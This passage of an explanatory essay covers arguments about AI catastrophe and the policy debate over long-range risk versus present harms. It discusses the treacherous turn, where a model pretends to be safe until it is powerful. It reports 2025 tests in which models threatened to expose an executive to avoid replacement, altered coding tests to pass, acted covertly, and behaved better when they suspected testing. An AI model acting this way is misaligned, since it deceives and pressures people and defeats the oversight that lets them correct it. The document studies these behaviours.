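Müller and Cannon's objection is still useful, because a defender who replies by choosing the instrumental sense of intelligence can no longer use human history as evidence for step 2 without some care. People came to dominate other animals partly through cooperation, shared norms and arguments about what to aim for. Instrumental skill alone may not achieve as much, so the defender has to show that it would.

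Hanson doubted that machines need to share human values. He argued that older generations already depend on younger ones with different values and protect themselves through laws and contracts, and that people could do the same with machines. Chalmers replied that the young are not vastly more powerful than the old, and that a far more powerful machine may have little to gain from human payments or from obeying human law. As an example, he cited encounters between invading and indigenous societies.

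### Danaher and the problem of evidence

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a machine's impeccable behavior over years of testing might show very little about its goals. A machine with bad goals that was still too weak to resist people would have good reason to behave well, so that they would trust it and give it more power. Once it was strong enough, it could act on those goals. He called this the treacherous turn.

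John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher in Ireland, sorted the debate into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis in *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012). His 2015 article *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters* discussed Bostrom's treacherous turn, a move he recognised from the philosophy of religion.

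Atheists often argue that some suffering has no point. The philosopher William Rowe's example was a fawn that burns slowly to death in a forest fire that nobody sees. If no good comes of it, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists, who believe in God but doubt our ability to know God's reasons, answer that we should not expect to see the point even if there is one, so our failure to find it is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Bostrom similarly argues that failing to find hostility in a machine is no evidence that the machine is safe.

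Critics of sceptical theism think this defense has unacceptable implications. If any suffering might serve a hidden good, it is unclear why anyone should rescue an injured fawn. If God may have hidden reasons for anything, he may have hidden reasons to deceive us, and then believers can't trust scripture. Danaher suggested that the treacherous turn might have similarly unacceptable implications. If good behavior is never evidence of safety, testing cannot show that any sufficiently capable machine is safe, and people would have to forgo any benefits it offered, including cures for diseases.

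Danaher thought people could respond to this result in two opposite ways. They could find it absurd and treat it as a refutation of the premises that led to it. But if they found the premises convincing, they would have another reason to fear such machines, since nobody could ever show that one was safe. Danaher thought that choosing between these responses requires settling what kind of possibility the argument needs. It is easy to show that a machine could be pretending, in the sense that nothing rules it out, but whether that should outweigh years of good behavior depends on how likely pretense is.

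A simple calculation shows that "never counts" is too strong. Suppose that before any tests, someone gives a machine a 70% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being unsafe and clumsy, and a 10% chance of being unsafe and good at pretending to be safe. Safe machines and pretenders pass every test, while a clumsy machine has a 50% chance of passing each one. After ten passes, the chance that the machine is unsafe has fallen from 30% to about 12.5%, because a clumsy machine would almost certainly have failed at least once. More passes cannot lower it below 12.5%, because safe machines and pretenders pass equally often.

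It also follows that anyone who would worry more after catching a machine in a lie must, to be consistent, worry at least a little less when a search for lies finds none. Advocates who cite bad behavior in tests as confirmation must therefore count good behavior as slightly reassuring.

Researchers could push the estimate below the floor in several ways. One is to test machines while they are too weak to pretend well, then add abilities in small steps. This helps if a weak system's goals carry over to its stronger successors, which is uncertain. Another is to examine a system's internal calculations instead of its behavior, since any planning to pretend must happen inside it. Researchers can only partly do this for current models.

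Chalmers proposed raising AI systems inside simulated worlds, with no information about us or hints that anyone had designed their surroundings, and watching how they behaved. He thought this was reasonable for early systems, but that a superintelligence would probably work out how to escape. Developers have since done nearly the opposite. They train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing, including a good deal about how people test AI. Chalmers expected that access to human writing would let a superintelligence model human psychology easily.

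A developer can also limit the damage by assuming that a machine may only be pretending to be safe, restricting what it can do, and having other systems and people check its work. These safeguards make the machine less useful and have to improve as its abilities grow. But they avoid both of Danaher's extremes, because people can benefit from the machine without first proving that it is safe.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

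Reports by developers and outside evaluators in these two years bear most directly on step 4, the claim that many goals give a machine a reason to resist control. They describe tests in which models sometimes interfered with a shutdown, broke rules to finish a task, or hid what they had done. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies worked as email agents in an invented firm. Some threatened to expose an executive's affair after learning that he planned to replace them, though nobody had told them to protect themselves. The experimenters had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the experiment shows that such behavior can occur but not how often it would in ordinary use. It is also a fair answer to Searle, since the threat was the same whether or not the model wanted anything.

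Step 3 gets some support from coding models that altered the tests meant to check their work instead of fixing the program. Training had rewarded them for passing the tests, which is not quite what their designers wanted. But the same models usually do what people ask, and training on human writing and human judgments plainly shapes their goals, so those goals are not picked at random from all the goals the orthogonality thesis allows.

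Danaher's problem has since become practical. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, and the behavior became much rarer. But the models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they thought so. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement would persist outside the tests.

On step 2, AI now does a growing share of AI research, so Davidson's r describes a real process, but nobody has yet watched that process for enough generations to learn whether the gains shrink. No test of a present system can show whether a far more capable one would keep the goals its designers gave it. There is no direct evidence for or against the claim in step 5 that a loss of control would be total and permanent.

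## Long-range risk and present harms

Governments had to decide what to do about AI while philosophers were still disputing the argument for catastrophe. Most of the officials and committees who examined that argument between 2016 and 2018 wanted to give superintelligence only a little attention and concentrate on present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss and unsafe products. Some critics went further and claimed that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from those harms.

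### The White House asks for advice

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI and a federal working group. The office held five public workshops with universities and other partners, including one on safety and control, and more than 2,000 people attended in all. It also invited written comments and received 161. According to the Future of Life Institute, many speakers at the early workshops, especially the one on law and governance, thought short-term concerns should come before those about general AI.

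People who took the catastrophe argument seriously also submitted comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts 14 submissions that MIRI chose because they dealt with safety and the long term. The excerpts show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion was.

Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, listed four topics that researchers could start on immediately. They included how to keep a learning machine from resisting interruption and how to keep it from creating problems just to be rewarded for solving them. Stephen Smith of AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it. He still called safety research urgent, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

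Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI rejected that description of the worry and, like Stuart Russell before him, saw the danger in badly specified goals. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language because he saw no quantifiable risk. People had made numerical estimates of the risk by then, although nobody could check them.

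### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It thought it prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want such concerns to be the main driver of policy.

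One of the council's reasons was that it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In a cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called human-level machines "very unlikely" by 2036. The council noted that attempts to turn narrow programs into general ones had made little progress, and that AI had a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

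The covering letter's forecast of "very unlikely" is hard to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's survey, which the council cited. The median answers in that survey imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2036. The council had some reason to discount the survey because of who answered it. It also observed that forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip, but that is equally a reason to doubt the letter's forecast for 2036.

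The council's other reason, which does not depend on dates, was that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities. If that is true, officials can choose these policies without knowing whether the risk of extinction is 0.4% or 3%.

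The claim was plausible in 2016. In its own submission, MIRI asked for technical research and recommended against broad regulation, as most other commenters did. It also called the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable. MIRI and the council therefore agreed on what to do next, though they disagreed about the size of the danger.

The claim that the same policies suit both long-range risks and present harms is less plausible now, because some proposals make sense only if loss of control is a real danger. Forbidding a company to let AI systems design their own successors, for example, would be expensive and would do little about biased hiring software. Even if the same policies suited both in 2016, a government that took the long-range fears seriously would have had reason to spend far more on the long-term research that the council recommended.

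In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

### Waiting for a warning

Barack Obama took much the same position in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, though he saw some sense in thinking, as a precaution, about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would see it coming and figure out what to do.

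Giving superintelligence a low priority was therefore safe only if warnings came early and someone acted on them. The council asked researchers what the warnings might be and got three kinds of answer:

- A single system can do a wide range of loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- One method works in areas that used to need several different methods.
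- Programs can use what they learned on one task to learn another much faster. A system trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

By the early 2020s, general-purpose language models could do everything in the last example, and the same kind of neural network had spread through language, image and speech processing. The robot has taken longer. Much of what the researchers described as a sign of approaching general AI happened in well under a decade. The council had recommended that officials monitor such milestones and report them, but that doesn't settle what officials should do when one is reached.

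Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a more general form of Obama's reasoning, which they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of its energy and computer chips, automate the whole economy, or hand it dangerous weapons. They could refuse at each point. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such checkpoints exist and note that worried researchers also rely on them when they call for a pause in AI development. People disagree about which checkpoints matter and which offer the best chance to intervene.

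### Stanford's panel

A month before the White House report, a Stanford-hosted panel reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The report is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's first in a planned series that grew out of the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, led the 17-member panel. Most members were AI researchers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but the panel also had outside experts such as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo.

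The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." It reasoned that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. It also warned that a fearful society might slow AI down or drive it underground, and so hinder work on safety.

The finding is limited in scope because the organizers had asked for AI's likely effects on a typical North American city by 2030 and had left out military uses. "No imminent threat" covers about 15 years, so a person who expects serious danger in 2050 can accept it. The panel went further in its overview, writing that superhuman robots of the kind seen in films were "probably" not even possible, but it gave no argument for this there. Its main reason for seeing no imminent threat has also become weaker, because AI agents now work on long tasks with little supervision,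 although people still set the tasks.

The panel took some distant problems seriously. It thought that in the long run most citizens might find their labor worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living, and that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth. So distance was not its only reason for setting loss of control aside. Its members seem to have considered a machine takeover far-fetched, unlike mass unemployment.

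The panel's list of present harms included surveillance, software that reflects its designers' biases, and speech recognition that works badly for women and people with accents. The panel asked for more government expertise and more research on fairness, security and privacy, but did not want "more" or "stricter" regulation as such.

The study published its third report on 10 November 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says the report covers topics from battlefield targeting to synthetic media and finds that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance."

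### The House of Lords

In April 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* after hearing 57 witnesses and receiving 223 written submissions. Its summary, quoted in the Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), describes many hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

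This is a judgment about proportion. The summary gives no probability or date for superintelligence, so a reader can't tell whether the committee thought it impossible, remote or a matter for others. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, complained about the omission. It cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before, against the suggestion that only a fantasist would fear such machines.

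A second Lords committee considered the question in 2024, soon after the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, wanted the government to do more for the AI industry, and ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* lists computing power, skills and support for startups among the committee's recommendations.

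The second committee was more careful than the first. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out. It also said that dangerous capabilities might spread rapidly and uncontrollably, and that there were no early-warning indicators of the kind Obama's approach had depended on.

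Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records a House of Lords debate in which one peer objected that the committee's report gave only seven of its 259 paragraphs to the risk of machines turning on people. The peer argued that protection against a potentially devastating event is worth paying for even if the event is unlikely, as with fire insurance. This is a fair reason to spend some money, but it doesn't show how much, since homeowners also ask how likely a fire is and what the insurance costs.

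### The statements of November 2026

In January 2026 British ministers were still cautious. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. The minister praised the AI Security Institute, a government body that had by then tested more than 30 models, and declined to speculate about new laws. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in an exchange three days earlier, the government said people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it.

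The emphasis had changed by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, which is close to the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

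A week earlier, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Guterres spoke of AI risks in general, while Burnham put loss of control first. Burnham also named a forum and a list of subjects, but indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

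In 2016 the White House council thought that fear of superintelligence should not drive policy. Ten years later a British prime minister made that fear the opening argument for an international agreement. But the earlier conclusions came from bodies that had collected comments and evidence and gave their reasons. A prime minister's appeal shows that the issue has become politically important, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. The House of Lords Library, which writes briefings for members, describes the likelihood of losing control of AI as uncertain.

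### The case that catastrophe talk displaces other concerns

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, published an essay in the *New York Times* called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that warnings about superintelligence from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom were a distraction from problems that AI was already causing. Her examples included crime-prediction software that wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones, and an advertising system that showed well-paid jobs to men more often than to women. She suggested that affluent white men were the loudest voices in the debate, and that superintelligence might look like the biggest threat to them because the existing harms mostly fell on other people.

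In *Nature* that October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, the law professor from the Stanford panel, argued more narrowly that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use, and that there were no agreed methods for measuring how those systems affect communities over time. They wanted studies that follow a system from its conception to its effects on the people it is used to judge.

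These arguments, and the many that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, combine the claims that attention is limited, that talk of catastrophe takes it away from present harms, and that technology companies gain from this. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Attention is limited in the short run, since a legislature has a fixed number of days in a session and a front page has room for only a few stories. Over several years, though, total attention can grow, because a frightening subject may attract people who would otherwise have ignored AI. Nordmann and Rip's complaint about ethicists' time fits a small profession better than a whole society.

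Stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, so they could draw attention away from present harms. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities, praised Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's "wonderful stories" but added that being easy to talk about doesn't make something the greatest risk. Bias in a credit-scoring program makes a duller story, even if it affects millions of people. None of this shows that attention is actually being drawn away.

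**Gains for companies.** In 2023 the editors of *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru noted that some of the people issuing warnings were also investing heavily in AI companies. Other writers have made a similar point about poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the charge that wealthy countries' focus on extinction increases investment in the digital economy while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

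But companies can also gain by dismissing the danger. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed it in 2016. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, later expressed skepticism about futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. So knowing that a company has a stake in the debate isn't even enough to predict which side it will take.

Critics who call talk of AI catastrophe a harmful distraction are claiming that it matters less than the present harms it draws attention from. They can't establish this without judging how likely catastrophe is, a question they usually want to set aside. If the chance is one in a billion, any attention taken from biased courts is wasted, but if it is 10%, some loss would be justified.

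### Shared causes and remedies

The opposing view is that work on one set of problems helps with the other. In 2018 Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argued that the dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" mattered less than the division between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. He thought presentists and futurists could both belong to the second group. They could promote better norms among AI researchers, study how to make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover all AI. He added that it would often be best to emphasize near-term AI, because policymakers and researchers were more interested in it.

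In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that the split between near-term and long-term camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention.

Present harms and long-range risks share some causes. A hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions may learn to reject women, because its designers gave it the goal of matching those decisions when they wanted good employees. Step 4 of the catastrophe argument begins with the same kind of error, but with a far more capable machine pursuing the wrong goal. People also struggle to find out why a neural network gave a particular answer, whether it was refusing a loan or proposing a plan.

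Present harms might also grow into a catastrophe without any superintelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could affect other, previously identified sources of existential risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it cannot recover.

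A skeptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same observations. What Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty holds that AI can destroy humanity only if people are careless, malicious or badly organized, and that society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, so it has little need to devote many resources to scenarios of machine takeover. The council's phrase "almost exactly the same policies" expresses a mild version of this view.

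Swoboda and colleagues give two good replies. The first is that people may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The second is that if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is true but gives no practical guidance. For example, advice to "reduce carelessness" doesn't help an engineer check whether a model is only pretending to be safe.

So the two kinds of problem share only some remedies. Reporting incidents, testing products before release and giving outsiders access to AI systems help with both. Swoboda and colleagues concede that other measures divide people who worry about different harms. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean prejudice out of the training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this does nothing to prevent it. When a budget can cover only one such project, the existence of shared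 remedies doesn't settle which to fund.

### What "near" and "long" mix together

In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" combine several distinctions. People may mean how capable the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain those effects are, or how extreme they would be. These often, but not always, go together.

| Issue | AI it requires | When the harm comes | Certainty | Extremity |
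|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased software in courts | Existing | Now | Well documented | Severe for individuals |
| AI help in making a deadly pathogen | Existing or slightly better | Possibly soon | Uncertain | Could be catastrophic |
| Widespread job loss | Existing and future | Over years or decades | Disputed | Large, but people could adjust |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Far more capable | Unknown | Speculative | Could be existential |

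The pathogen is the hardest case to classify as either a long-range risk or a present harm. Swoboda and colleagues recall that in 2022 researchers easily got an AI system designed to find medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. This did not require superintelligence, so the problem is near in one sense, but the worst outcome would be extreme.

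*Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines, combines the question of when a problem would arise with the question of how certain it is. It defines short-term problems as those of current technology, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and long-term problems as those of future systems, which it calls hypothetical or at best uncertain. Under these definitions, a problem of future systems counts as uncertain even if the evidence for it is strong. The review puts autonomous weapons and interference in democratic processes in a category for documents that cover both short-term and long-term problems.

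Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme narrows some disagreements. Two people may both accept that extreme harms deserve attention and disagree only about whether current AI could cause them, a question that tests can help answer.

### Testing whether the headlines distract people

The claim about attention is partly about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

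Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

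The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected opinions about present harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

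| Opinion about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
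| Their impact would be large | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The one decrease, in the second study's finding on impact, is what the displacement argument predicts, and it only just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third study did not reproduce it, and that study's uncorrected p-value suggests that a drop of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely. The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little strong. The table supports Hoes and Gilardi's more careful wording, that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

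Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction has made the public forget about bias and job loss. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

### Funding, law and newsrooms

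The experiments can't show what happens in institutions. A participant can raise every rating at once, but a foundation that gives $5 million more to research on extinction has $5 million less for other work, such as research on discrimination. Such decisions are made by a small group of funders, editors, legislators and their staff, while the participants were members of the public who had signed up for online studies.

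The experiment also differed from ordinary life, because participants read five headlines and answered at once, while newspaper readers see such stories for years. It did not test the effect of editors replacing stories about bias with stories about extinction, which could leave readers knowing less about present harms even if reading about extinction never makes anyone care less about those harms.

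Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional claims by breaking the displacement argument into premises. According to the argument, discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. These effects together are supposed to distract from real harms. For each effect, they asked whether it is happening, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

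They found the causal claims mostly unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, and probably for the growth in worry too. Executives already dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using agreements that kept staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would not fit a strategy of advertising danger. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

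The Newsom example is out of date, since in 2025 he signed a narrower law on the largest models. Their evidence on trends is also weaker than it looks. They draw on a 2023 analysis by a writer named Grunewald to report that searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations working on it continued to receive funding. But if newspapers went from 100 articles a month on present harms and five on extinction to 200 on each, coverage of present harms would double while its share fell from 95% to 50%. The dispute depends on how many articles on present harms there would have been if nobody had written about extinction, and neither figure shows that.

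One of the paper's authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so readers may want to check the paper's examples carefully. The authors concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction in principle and in practice. They conclude, reasonably, that critics have not shown that it does so on any large scale. Critics of the catastrophe argument have often demanded evidence for its steps, and their own claim that such talk causes distraction needs evidence too.

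The question was still open in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, calls the distraction claim "contested". It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since Hoes and Gilardi's result concerns public worry while the other work concerns what powerful institutions choose to discuss. The review lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the matters the experiments leave unsettled.

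Experts' worries have not converged on extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full results of the survey of 272 experts that Axios reported on. Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on the most lists (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied at 21.6%. The five-year limit favors present harms, but the top risks still include both old and new worries, and none dominates.

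Campaigners have found that warning of extinction is not a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the scenario to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that result holds up, people who fear extinction and want stricter rules for AI have a practical reason to campaign about present harms.
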